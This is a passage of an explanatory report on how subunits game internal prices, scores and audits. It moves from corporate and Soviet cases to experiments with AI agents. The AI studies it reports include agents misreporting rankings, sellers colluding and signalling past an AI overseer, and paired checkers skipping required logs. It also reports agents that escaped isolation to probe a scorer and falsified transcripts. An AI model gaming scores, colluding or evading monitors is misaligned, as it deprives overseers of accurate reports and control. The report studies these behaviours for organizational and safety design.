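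The markups also became extreme. *Toshiba Accounting Scandal Highlights Issues in Corporate Governance*, a September 2015 article, puts masking prices at almost five times the cost of the parts. The investigating lawyers found that between September 2012 and March 2013 Toshiba passed parts through its own subsidiaries to the manufacturers at four to eight times cost.

### Pressure from the top

Toshiba's presidents met with each business monthly and set targets for improving profit, which they called "challenges". In February 2009, Atsutoshi Nishida asked the computer business for another ¥16 billion in profit with about a month left in the financial year. At its usual profit margin of about 1.5%, the business would have needed more than ¥1 trillion in extra sales, but its sales for the whole year were only ¥955 billion. A month earlier, Nishida had threatened to sell the business if it didn't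 improve its result by at least ¥10 billion.

Nishida's successor, Norio Sasaki, criticized the practice but continued it. In October 2009, the head of the computer business wanted to repay part of the "debt" and return to normal accounts. Sasaki said this was a bad idea while the company was in trouble. In January 2011, he threatened to lower the business's bonus rating by two grades if it used a good quarter to repay more than planned and then only met its budget.

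On September 27, 2012, Sasaki demanded a further ¥12 billion in profit within three days. The next day, managers presented measures worth ¥11.9 billion, including ¥10.4 billion from the parts deals and from moving costs and income between quarters. This plan led to parts being routed through subsidiaries at four to eight times cost.

According to the 2015 article, nobody appears to have taken money for themselves, and the fraud came from executives who wanted the company to look good and employees who wanted to protect their positions. An earlier investigation had found that top managers were involved but didn't settle whether they had ordered false accounts. Hisao Tanaka, the president who resigned in July 2015, denied giving such orders. The three lawyers concluded that Nishida, Sasaki, Tanaka and two former finance chiefs had breached their duties over the parts deals and should pay damages.

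### Why internal audit didn't stop it

In March 2011, Toshiba's internal auditors reported that the manufacturers had about a month's worth of parts at the end of 2010, although they should have held about five days' worth. The auditors warned that changes in the outstanding markup, then ¥25.4 billion, had a large effect on reported profit. They recommended lower masking prices and a record of who approved each change.

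The business replied with a plan to return to normal by March 2014. In April 2012 it presented another plan, which would have reduced the balance by ¥14.2 billion in the first year. Instead the balance grew by more than twice that amount, because Sasaki wouldn't accept repayment unless the business first earned enough from selling computers.

The auditors had little power to overrule Sasaki, because their department reported to the president. They also reported to the board's audit committee, but from June 2011 its chair was Fumio Muraoka, who had been finance chief when the parts deals grew. Makoto Kubo, the next finance chief, took over as chair in 2014. Kubo had told Tanaka in 2013 that he opposed increasing the deals but would follow the president's decision. Both men had approved or tolerated the deals before chairing the committee, and neither reported the problem to the board as chair.

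Employees objected too. In December 2008, the head of accounting in the computer business warned Tanaka, then in charge of purchasing, that cosmetic profits would hide the danger from the staff who needed to act on it. Four years later, the head of a Chinese subsidiary that had been ordered to buy $48 million worth of memory and hard disks asked whether top management really wanted the purchase. It went ahead and added an estimated ¥3.4 billion to the quarter's profit.

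Unlike a purely internal price, Toshiba's method depended on outside companies, because the contract manufacturers had to agree to take the extra parts. In October 2008, the head of the computer business warned that it would be hard to get their agreement in December, when their financial year ended. Two subunits of one organization wouldn't have this obstacle. A coding agent could sell an unfinished module to a testing agent on Sunday, collect the credits, and buy it back at a higher price on Monday. The trade would raise the coding agent's score that week and lower it the next, and the testing agent would lose nothing by cooperating. Headquarters can prevent this by crediting profit only when work reaches a user who won't return it.

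### Cheap internal loans and self-chosen values

A subunit can damage the organization without manipulating anything if headquarters sets the wrong internal price. The Swiss bank UBS lost more than $18 billion in 2007 on investments linked to American mortgages. According to its 2008 report to shareholders, its trading businesses could borrow from the bank at below-market rates, and those rates took little account of how hard an investment would be to sell.

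Suppose a unit borrows at 5.0% internally to buy securities that yield 5.4%, but the market would charge 5.5% to finance them because they are hard to sell. On $10 billion, the unit reports a profit of $40 million a year, although at market rates it would lose $10 million. Cheap internal loans contributed to UBS's losses, as did the bank's misjudgment of the securities' risk. The loans made large positions look profitable, even if the unit's accounts were accurate. An AI agent that pays too little for accelerator hours would waste them in the same way, if it responds to prices at all.

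A unit can manipulate its accounts more easily when it estimates the value of its own holdings. In early 2012, a JPMorgan office in London held huge positions in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Dealers quoted two prices for each contract, a lower one at which they would buy and a higher one at which they would sell. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the traders had usually valued their positions near the midpoint between these prices, but started choosing more favorable values as their losses grew.

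A separate group at the bank checked these prices, but it was small and accepted values within the range. The positions eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, and JPMorgan reduced its reported income for the first quarter of 2012 by $459 million.

Small biases can add up when headquarters checks each value separately. Suppose the testing agent finds 100 bugs and headquarters accepts any value between 40 and 60 credits for each. If the agent always chooses 60, every entry passes, but the total is 1,000 credits higher than it would be at the midpoint. Headquarters would have to look at all 100 values together to see the bias, because honest errors would fall on both sides of the midpoint.

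### False output in Soviet factories

Soviet enterprises are the longest-recorded case of units working under prices and targets set from above. A manager who missed the output target could lose a bonus or a career, and some managers reported goods that didn't exist. *Forging Success*, by the historian Mark Harrison, uses archival records to study accounting fraud by Soviet managers between 1943 and 1962.

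Harrison found that false accounting was apparently widespread in some industries and periods. It commonly involved a conspiracy, because a manager who invented output usually needed help from the people who kept or checked the accounts. The authorities were often lenient, perhaps because they also depended on good production figures. Harrison's source records cover much more than a single scandal, but they include only the cases that officials found and recorded, so they can't show what share of managers cheated.

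### Which behaviors are most likely

No study has compared how often these behaviors occur, so the ranking below is a judgment about what to expect wherever a subunit controls a number used to calculate its own score. The behaviors that need the fewest special conditions come first.

| Rank | Behavior | What the subunit needs | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses favorable values within an accepted range | Some room for judgment | One striking case, JPMorgan |
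| 2 | Moves results between periods | A scoring date and control over when entries appear | Systematic study of one conglomerate by Guidry and colleagues, and the Toshiba case |
| 3 | Overproduces to lower unit cost | High fixed costs and a score based on unit cost or profit | Systematic data on car models and interviews at one company by Brüggen and colleagues |
| 4 | Moves costs or profit to another account | Influence over prices or cost labels | Mixed studies of defense contractors, and the ADM case |
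| 5 | Books profit on goods it will buy back | A willing partner and accounts that record the profit too early | One striking case, Toshiba |
| 6 | Invents output | False records and usually accomplices | Archival cases from Soviet enterprises |

The first behavior has weaker evidence than the next two, but it ranks above them because a subunit can do it without making an easily disproved false statement, and perhaps without noticing the bias. UBS's cheap loans are not in the table because the units didn't control the price.

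The last two behaviors may deserve to rank higher for AI agents. Toshiba needed outside manufacturers to agree, but an agent's trading partner may be a copy of the same model. A Soviet manager usually needed accomplices to invent output, while an agent that both runs the tests and writes the test log can fabricate results alone.

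## How AI agents behave under the same incentives

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI agents exploit loopholes like these. Some agents misreported as soon as they could benefit from it, while others stayed honest even when a lie might have helped them. Their behavior depended a lot on the model and on how the task was worded.

### False rankings when lying pays

Headquarters can assign machines without prices by asking each agent to rank the machines. Suppose the testing, coding and research agents each need one machine, and there is a fast, a medium and a slow one. All three agents prefer faster machines. The testing agent has first priority on every machine, the coding agent second and the research agent third.

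Under the *Boston rule*, named after the city's former system for assigning schools, each machine goes permanently to the highest-priority agent that ranked it first. Only leftover machines go to agents that ranked them lower. If every agent ranks the machines honestly, the research agent gets the slow one. If the research agent falsely ranks the medium machine first, it gets that machine immediately, and the coding agent gets the slow one. *Deferred acceptance* removes the gain from ranking falsely by keeping every assignment provisional until the end. After losing the fast machine, the coding agent can then take the medium one from the research agent.

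*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested both rules and three others on GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents applied to five others, for example as job seekers to companies. Each applicant knew everyone's true preferences and could submit a ranking that differed from its own. The researchers ran each combination of rule, model, scenario and preferences 100 times.

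Under the Boston rule, agents misreported heavily, and those that did often got a better match while leaving someone else with a worse one. Under deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof for applicants, close to 100% of agents' rankings were honest in most settings. In the two settings that matched an earlier experiment with people, agents ranked honestly 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. Under a variant of deferred acceptance that isn't strategyproof, honesty rose to about 70% among people but fell to 87% among agents. Agents therefore followed the incentives more closely than people did, although their lies under the variant often backfired.

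Lying never helps under a strategyproof rule, but agents sometimes did it anyway. Under *top trading cycles*, a strategyproof rule that lets applicants swap their priorities, Gemini's rate of honest rankings mostly fell between 70% and 90%. Its false rankings there are better described as mistakes than as gaming. Averaged over all the rules, agents ranked honestly slightly less often when the wording made them job seekers (58%) than when it made them students or parents (62%), although the underlying problem was the same.

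Letting the agents negotiate without a rule usually worked worse. Hoshino and colleagues counted an outcome as stable if no two agents would both have preferred each other to the partners they got. When the program paired agents at random to talk, at most 60% of outcomes were stable in any setting, compared with at least 86% under deferred acceptance.

### What a manager agent wrote and what it did

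When an AI agent acts as headquarters, its messages may reveal little about how it allocates resources. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm with a founder, a manager and two traders, all played by Llama-3.3-70B. The founder put the manager under one of five levels of competitive pressure, ranging from one where it didn't matter which trader was ahead to one where whoever was last would lose capital every round until results improved. The manager then wrote each trader a review and divided 2 units of capital between them.

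Explicit threats to take capital away appeared in 32.0% of the founder's private statements but in only 0.3% of the manager's messages to traders. However, the manager did divide capital less evenly at the higher levels. At the two lowest levels, where the founder attached no consequences to rank, the average gap between the traders was 0.55, a split of about 1.28 to 0.72. At the three higher levels, the gap was 0.85, or about 1.43 to 0.58, an increase of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.44).

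The gap was largest at the second-highest level, not the highest, and the effect is uncertain without that level. Zhang and colleagues detected threats with a list of phrases that they hadn't checked against human judgment, and the list missed three threats of dismissal that they noticed themselves. The manager also didn't usually say the opposite of what it did. In the fifth of reviews where both the tone and the change in capital had a clear direction, the two tended to agree. The experiment used one model and two traders, and it didn't test whether a careful reader of the full reviews could have guessed the allocations.

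### Narrow tasks and lost constraints

Dividing up the work can harm an organization's results even if no agent has a score to game. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten of them, based on cases brought by US federal agencies, the agents wrote a consulting proposal. One proposal was for increasing a regional bank's market share and profits, a goal that regulators had accused Countrywide Financial of pursuing through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, using data in which the most popular articles were often false. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

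Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, their business scores were 0.55 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and their ethics scores were 0.48 lower. An AI grader measured ethics against the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also rated teams lower, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the difference.

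Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to task decomposition. A manager agent split the job into pieces, and any constraint it left out of a piece tended to be lost, whereas a single agent had to consider the whole problem. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while the teams relied on language models without explicit safeguards in 37 of 50 runs.

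Agents rarely repaired the damage their colleagues did. In the consulting teams, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. In one software run, an agent wrote a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had designed a more balanced method but approved the strategy anyway.

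The speech-recognition company could have the same problem. Suppose its customers have forbidden it to train on their recordings, but the research agent has been told only to reduce errors. The agent might use the recordings without lying to anyone. Internal prices wouldn't discourage this unless headquarters charged for the recordings. Headquarters could also block access to them.

The size of the ethics gap depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 on the news task because single agents and teams improved equally. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed none. The lack of a gap doesn't necessarily mean the GPT models behaved ethically, since GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. Changing the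 team's size or structure made little difference.

### Sellers that held out for high prices

When an internal market has several suppliers, they may also collude to keep prices high. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five buyers and five sellers trade over 30 rounds. Each lot of metal was worth $100 to each buyer and cost each seller $80. In the main experiments, all the agents were GPT-4.1, and sellers could usually send one another a message each round.

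Some sellers also received a warning from their chief executive that management scored them on the average price of their completed trades and would decommission them if their margins were too low. In some sessions, a separate AI overseer read the messages and, if it found blatant collusion, cut all later ones to five characters each.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
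| No messages | $87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and executive's warning | $96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, overseer and warning | $96.16 | 450 |

Sellers coordinated more when they could send messages. The overseer reduced this coordination, even though some sellers kept signaling with a single character, such as a downward arrow. But when sellers also received the executive's warning, the overseer hardly affected prices. The warning rewarded high prices rather than profit, and sellers charged more. They didn't earn more in total, probably because they lost trades by holding out for better prices, although profits varied too much between sessions to be sure. Similarly, a testing agent scored on its average price per run could turn away useful orders to keep that average high.

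These prices don't prove collusion, because with five buyers, five sellers and a limit of one lot each per round, any price between $80 and $100 could clear the market. Agrawal and colleagues also acknowledge that the warning may simply have made each seller more stubborn.

### Testing whether anyone enforces a high price

A cartel lasts only if cheating is unprofitable. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market and forcing one seller to cut its price in the copy. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy. A rival that punishes the cut might also drop to 1.63 in the next round, while the price in the original market stays at 1.81. If the rival doesn't react, nobody is enforcing the high price.

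Of nine untrained agents in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Other agents often charged high prices because they followed a fixed rule or misread the market. Most of those that wrote about starting price wars never started one.

Training changed this, at least for a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. When it trained against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed markup regardless of its rival's price. It learned to match price cuts when it trained against a rival that undercut it, and in four of nine training runs this made cheating unprofitable. An organization that trains agents on their market profits may therefore teach them whatever behavior their trading partners reward.

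High prices are harder to sustain when there are more sellers or when the sellers differ from one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices rose by 22% with two patient agents and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. When one of two agents considered only the current round, prices rose by 10%.

In an internal market, a moderate markup mainly distorts the accounts. In the earlier example where a test run costs 20 credits, a 22% markup would reduce the coding agent's orders from 40 runs to about 38. The organization's weekly gain before fixed costs, 1,600 credits, would fall by only 5, but about 166 credits would move to the suppliers' accounts, making the suppliers look more productive than they are.

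### Agents that approved each other's work unseen

Agents that check one another's work can collude even without an internal price. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that each tested a piece of code and then judged the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept work only after reading the complete log, but the channel between the agents was far too small to carry one. Each agent earned 10 points for a correct verdict, and accepting usually earned the points. Many rewarded pairs began to accept each other's work based on summaries, while pairs that never received a reward never colluded.

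For each of three models, Cahyono then reran 15 pairs that had already accepted each other's work twice, starting from that point under different conditions.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each violation costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
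| Reward stops, and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of rounds in which both agents accepted work without the required log.*

Replacing one agent worked only partly. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but its partner still accepted it in 56–99% of its own verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion usually returned, even when the newcomer was a different model (69 of 90 runs).

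Accepting a summary is a reasonable response to a rule that nobody can follow. The colluding agents still checked quality, rejecting planted faults in 133 of 135 cases once the channel could carry full logs. All the pairs had started colluding within ten rewarded rounds, and slower pairs might have given it up more easily. For headquarters, the main lesson is that changing a score may not undo a habit that the old score produced, if the agents remember it.

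### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

One case outside a designed experiment occurred during an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the report, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

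Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsified passages. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and its data missed a small part of the activity. The case shows what agents can do, but not how often they would do it in ordinary work.

### How AI subunits differ from people

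A sentence about decommissioning was enough to change how GPT-4.1 sellers set prices, even though an AI agent has no bonus or career to protect. Headquarters can delete such a sentence much more easily than it can change what a manager fears. A tendency that comes from training on a score, or from a memory of past rewards, is harder to remove.

Agents can find partners quickly. In the OpenAI case, more than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours, and some formed teams with exact duplicates of themselves working on the same task. Cahyono cites a study in which models that couldn't communicate were more likely to make matching choices if they came from the same family. Using different models for testing and coding should therefore help somewhat, but Cahyono also found that collusion can spread from one model to another.

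Agents can also find flaws faster than people. At Mirage, nearly four months passed before a user split one request into three bids. Within hours of setting up their message board, OpenAI's agents worked out how to generate the codes that proved a task was solved. They didn't use the codes because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them. Some agents may not need to experiment. Hoshino and colleagues saw agents name allocation rules and the best strategies for them, although the prompts mentioned neither.

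Headquarters can rerun an agent's decisions, though not exactly. When Tran and Yu copied a market without changing anything, models they ran with the program vLLM gave the same response in 94–98% of calls, but models they reached through OpenAI's interface did so in only 23–45%. A difference between two single runs may therefore be due to chance. Headquarters also needs records that the agents can't edit.

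### Which kinds of gaming to expect

The table sorts the behaviors by how strongly the evidence suggests AI agents will show them. "Likely" means one agent can gain quickly by making an obvious change to a report, a request or the timing of an entry. "Conjecture" means the agent would also have to plan over several periods or find a willing partner, and these experiments didn't test whether agents do either.

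| Behavior | Case among people | Evidence from AI agents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| False preferences | School-choice experiments | Hoshino and colleagues | Observed |
| Bids below true value | Mirage | GPT-5-mini in first-price auctions | Observed |
| Partners skip a required check | Soviet managers and bookkeepers | Cahyono | Observed |
| Falsified records | Soviet factories | METR, on a small scale | Observed |
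| Inflated resource requests | Google's Borg | No direct test | Likely |
| One request split into several | Mirage | No direct test | Likely |
| Favorable values within an accepted range | JPMorgan | No direct test | Likely |
| Costs moved past the scoring date | Toshiba | No direct test | Likely |
| Hoarding for future shortages | Google's quota buyers | No direct test | Conjecture |
| Overproduction to lower unit cost | American car makers | No direct test | Conjecture |
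| Sales that the seller later reverses | Toshiba | No direct test | Conjecture |

Even the likely behaviors depend on agents noticing what their score rewards. Agents that ignore a stated budget, as many did in the budget experiments, may also overlook chances to game it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* doesn't test whether agents notice such chances, because a program calculates which confidence level would give an agent the highest payoff and submits it.

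### The case for relying on honest agents

If developers can train agents to be honest, or give them all the company's objective, elaborate defenses against gaming may be a waste of effort. The best evidence for this view comes from the traders in the simulated firm. They reported their positions to the manager, which used the reports to divide the capital and couldn't check them. The traders misreported in only 4 of 1,200 decisions. They misreported 23 times in a version where a false report could gain them nothing, so errors probably account for many of the false reports. But Zhang and colleagues point out that they didn't establish that lying would have benefited the traders.

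Two results also support this view. Opus 4.5's better training nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents in two of three settings, and Cahyono's agents went back to rejecting bad work as soon as they could follow the rule. In both cases, the problem shrank without fines or auctions.

A common objective isn't enough, though. The agents in Shen and colleagues' teams shared a goal and had no budgets to defend, yet they lost constraints that a single agent kept. OpenAI's agents cooperated very well, but their common goal was to pass the evaluation, not to do what the company wanted. An agent that is honest in one setting also won't necessarily be honest in another. It may never misstate its position but still see a false ranking as a normal move in a game, especially if its instructions are to get the best result for the person it represents.

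Most of the reassuring results also come from models that hadn't been trained on the score they were judged by. The traders and the matching agents knew the incentives only from their prompts. The speech-recognition company can reasonably start by asking such agents what they need if it uses them for a short project, but it has much less reason to expect their reports to stay honest if it trains them for months on their internal profits.

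## Audits that reduced misreporting in firms

A company that trains its agents on their internal profits needs a way to check what they report. An *audit* compares a subunit's report with evidence that the subunit doesn't control, and attaches consequences to the result. The studies in this section again involve people.

### How much auditing it takes

Suppose a false report gains a subunit g credits. With probability p, headquarters discovers it, takes back the gain and charges a penalty F. On average, the subunit gains g − p(g + F) by lying, so lying doesn't pay when

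p × (g + F) ≥ g

Suppose the testing agent can gain 40 credits by overstating the cost of a batch of test runs. Headquarters audits 10% of reports, and an audit exposes 80% of the false reports it examines, so p is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The condition becomes 0.08 × (40 + F) ≥ 40, which requires a penalty of at least 460 credits. If headquarters can't charge more than 200 credits, perhaps because the agent has only 200 to lose, p has to be at least 40/240, or about 0.167, so headquarters has to audit about 21% of reports.

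If headquarters only corrects false reports and takes back the gain, the penalty F is zero, and a subunit can expect to gain by lying unless detection is certain. With a maximum penalty of 200 credits, an auditor that detects fewer than one in six of the false reports it audits can't deter the lie, even if it audits every report.

Large penalties are hard on subunits that make honest mistakes. Suppose an honest agent files 100 reports a week, and 8% of them contain an error. If headquarters audits ten of them, with an 80% chance of catching each error, it will find 0.64 errors a week on average. At a penalty of 460 credits per error, the agent would lose about 294 credits a week. Headquarters could punish only errors that favor the agent, but if honest errors go both ways equally, the agent would still lose about 147 credits a week.

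### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor may also have reasons to overlook problems. The best evidence comes from outside audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, not from audits within a firm. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

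The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

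In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a reformed audit system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the reform. Each of these plants had to use a randomly chosen auditor, whom a central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited plants of this type themselves.

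In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, compares the results for all pollutants.

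| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, apparently because it cost auditors less to write down a number just below the limit than to measure a clean plant properly.

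In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the reformed plants than at plants under the old system, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors. About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, but the main results held when Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this.

The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. But it began at all the reformed plants at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

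Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements.

In Gujarat, auditors reported about 35% as many violations as the back-checks found under the old system, and about 86% under the reformed one. If these were the chances that an audit exposes a false cost report in the testing agent example, and the penalty were still 200 credits, headquarters would have to audit 48% of reports with the old kind of auditor but only 19% with the reformed kind.

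The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the deterrence condition, since better audits made detection more likely for every plant, but only the worst polluters faced much risk of a harsh penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of its actions against plants at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of those against plants at over ten times the limit.

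### To whom the checker answers

In a firm, a business unit's *controller*, the finance manager who runs its accounts, does much of the checking. Controllers help the unit's manager make decisions, but they also have to report the unit's performance accurately to headquarters. A controller whose raises depend on the unit's manager is in a similar position to an auditor whom the plant can replace.

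Indjejikian and Matejka (2006), in *Organizational slack in decentralized firms*, found that unit managers had easier performance targets where controllers focused more on helping those managers than on informing headquarters. Targets were also easier in growing units, where headquarters probably knew less about what the unit could achieve.

Matejka (2002), in *Management accounting in organizational design*, surveyed managers and controllers in 104 units of six large international firms. Managers rated their targets on a five-point scale from easy to practically unattainable. Controllers counted as more autonomous if the unit, rather than headquarters, decided matters such as the controller's pay and the unit's accounting methods. Targets were about 0.13 points easier when controller autonomy was one standard deviation higher, a modest difference. The relationship was statistically significant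 in four of the six firms.

Closer supervision of controllers also had a drawback. Controllers with less autonomy had less influence on the unit's business decisions. Unit managers also rated these controllers' services somewhat lower, though this difference could have been due to chance.

Emphasizing a controller's duty to headquarters can also increase misreporting. Maas and Matějka (2009), in *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers*, surveyed 134 controllers. Where firms emphasized this duty more, controllers felt more conflict between their two roles and were less sure what their job was. Both problems were associated with more misreporting of data in the unit.

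These findings may be compatible. Before the year starts, a manager can get an easy target by understating what the unit can do, but misreporting may also involve the results reported at year-end. A controller who answers to headquarters may prevent the understatement but lose the manager's trust and hear less about misreporting at year-end. A manager with a harder target also has more reason to falsify results. But these are surveys, so the causes could run the other way. For example, headquarters may tighten its control over a controller because it already distrusts the unit's figures.

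*Why business unit controllers create budget slack* (2010) describes an experiment with 136 management accountants that tested whether controllers who take part in a unit's decisions give in more easily to pressure to build slack into its budget. It found that personality played a crucial role in how controllers responded to that pressure. In a review of experiments on controllers, Hartmann warns that close relationships with local managers may make controllers less independent and the unit's reports less objective.

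An AI organization can separate the two roles more cheaply than most firms. One agent could advise the coding agent on its budget, while another, which takes instructions only from headquarters, checks the coding agent's accounts. The checking agent would know less about the unit, so it would need direct access to the logs.

### Internal audit and misconduct by management

Large companies also have internal audit departments, which are supposed to help the board's audit committee monitor senior managers. Ege (2015) combined several measures of these departments' quality into one score. Companies with higher scores were less likely to have management misconduct, even after adjusting for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. Misconduct here includes bribery and misleading disclosures as well as accounting fraud, as Ege (2013) explains in *Does Internal Audit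 Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*

Ege's results are consistent with deterrence but don't prove it. Honest managers may be more willing to pay for good auditors, in which case the managers' honesty would explain both the better department and the lower rate of misconduct. The benefit may also look smaller than it is if a good department uncovers misconduct that a poor one would miss, or larger if it settles problems before outsiders hear of them.

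Quality is also of little use if managers can ignore the auditors, as happened at Toshiba.

### Coding audits in the English health service

When a subunit files thousands of small claims, auditors can check a sample and look for bias. England's National Health Service (NHS) did this in its internal market. Under Payment by Results, local public purchasers paid hospitals a set price for each type of treatment. By 2008/09, the system covered more than 90% of acute inpatient care. The price depended on the codes hospitals recorded for diagnoses and procedures, so a hospital could earn more by making its patients look sicker than they were.

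The Audit Commission, a public watchdog, piloted audits of these codes in 2006. *Findings of the national PbR data Assurance Framework* reports that 11.9% of cases in the pilot were in the wrong payment group, and that the errors affected 5% to 14% of the value of the payments sampled. A national program followed in 2007/08.

In its first year, the program audited about 50,000 episodes of care worth more than £72 million. According to *Audit finds no proof of coding gaming*, by HFMA, an association for health service finance staff, the errors were worth about £3.5 million, or 5% of the sample. Overcharges and undercharges almost canceled out, whereas if hospitals had been exaggerating systematically, most of the errors would have been in their favor. The commission concluded that there was no real evidence of systematic gaming.

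The table shows how the results for inpatient care developed.

| Period | Average error rate affecting payment | Net effect on purchasers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007/08 | 9.4% | Close to zero |
| 2008/09 | 8% | Close to zero |
| 2009/10 | Slightly higher than the year before | Undercharged by less than 1% |
| 2012/13 | 8.0% | Undercharged by 0.3% |

The fall in the second year came with better coding. Russell (2009) reports that the share of incorrect diagnosis and procedure codes dropped from 16.5% to 12%. HFMA's *Boost for accuracy but coding errors remain* reports that the commission attributed the increase in 2009/10 to more detailed payment groups, which made a small coding mistake more likely to change the price. In more than a quarter of hospital trusts that year, purchasers would have paid 2–8% more if the coding had been correct, so those hospitals were losing money through their own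 mistakes.

Three years later, the error rate was still 8.0%. The Audit Commission also reported higher error rates for 2012/13 in emergency departments (16.4%) and outpatient care (9.8%). Purchasers had paid 2.9% too little for the emergency care in the sample and 1.4% too much for the outpatient care.

These figures can't show how much the audits helped. Every hospital trust in England had an audit in 2008/09, so there was no unaudited group for comparison, and coders might have improved with practice anyway. The averages could also hide a few trusts that did exaggerate, since error rates in 2008/09 ranged from 1% to 40% across trusts. An audit that compares codes with a hospital's own records will also miss any treatment that those records misdescribe.

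The choice of hospitals also matters for measuring progress. In 2013/14, auditors visited 40 trusts that had made many errors in earlier audits and 10 drawn at random, according to CHKS's *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS*. Targeting bad performers finds more errors per visit, but their average is a poor guide to the whole system. Headquarters can target bad performers and still measure progress if it calculates the trend from the random sample alone.

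As with JPMorgan's valuations, the direction of an agent's errors can be more informative than their number. An agent whose cost reports are wrong 8% of the time, but equally often in both directions, probably needs better records, while one that is wrong only 3% of the time, but always in its own favor, warrants closer investigation. Checking the direction of errors also makes large penalties less dangerous, because headquarters can reserve them for a pattern that honest mistakes would rarely produce.

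### Comparing a project's results with its promises

Some reports are forecasts, which nobody can check when a subunit makes them. If the research agent says an experiment that uses 300 accelerator hours will be worth 120 credits to the company, headquarters has to wait for the result. Companies face the same problem when a division asks for money to build a factory, but they can review the project afterward and compare its results with the division's forecast.

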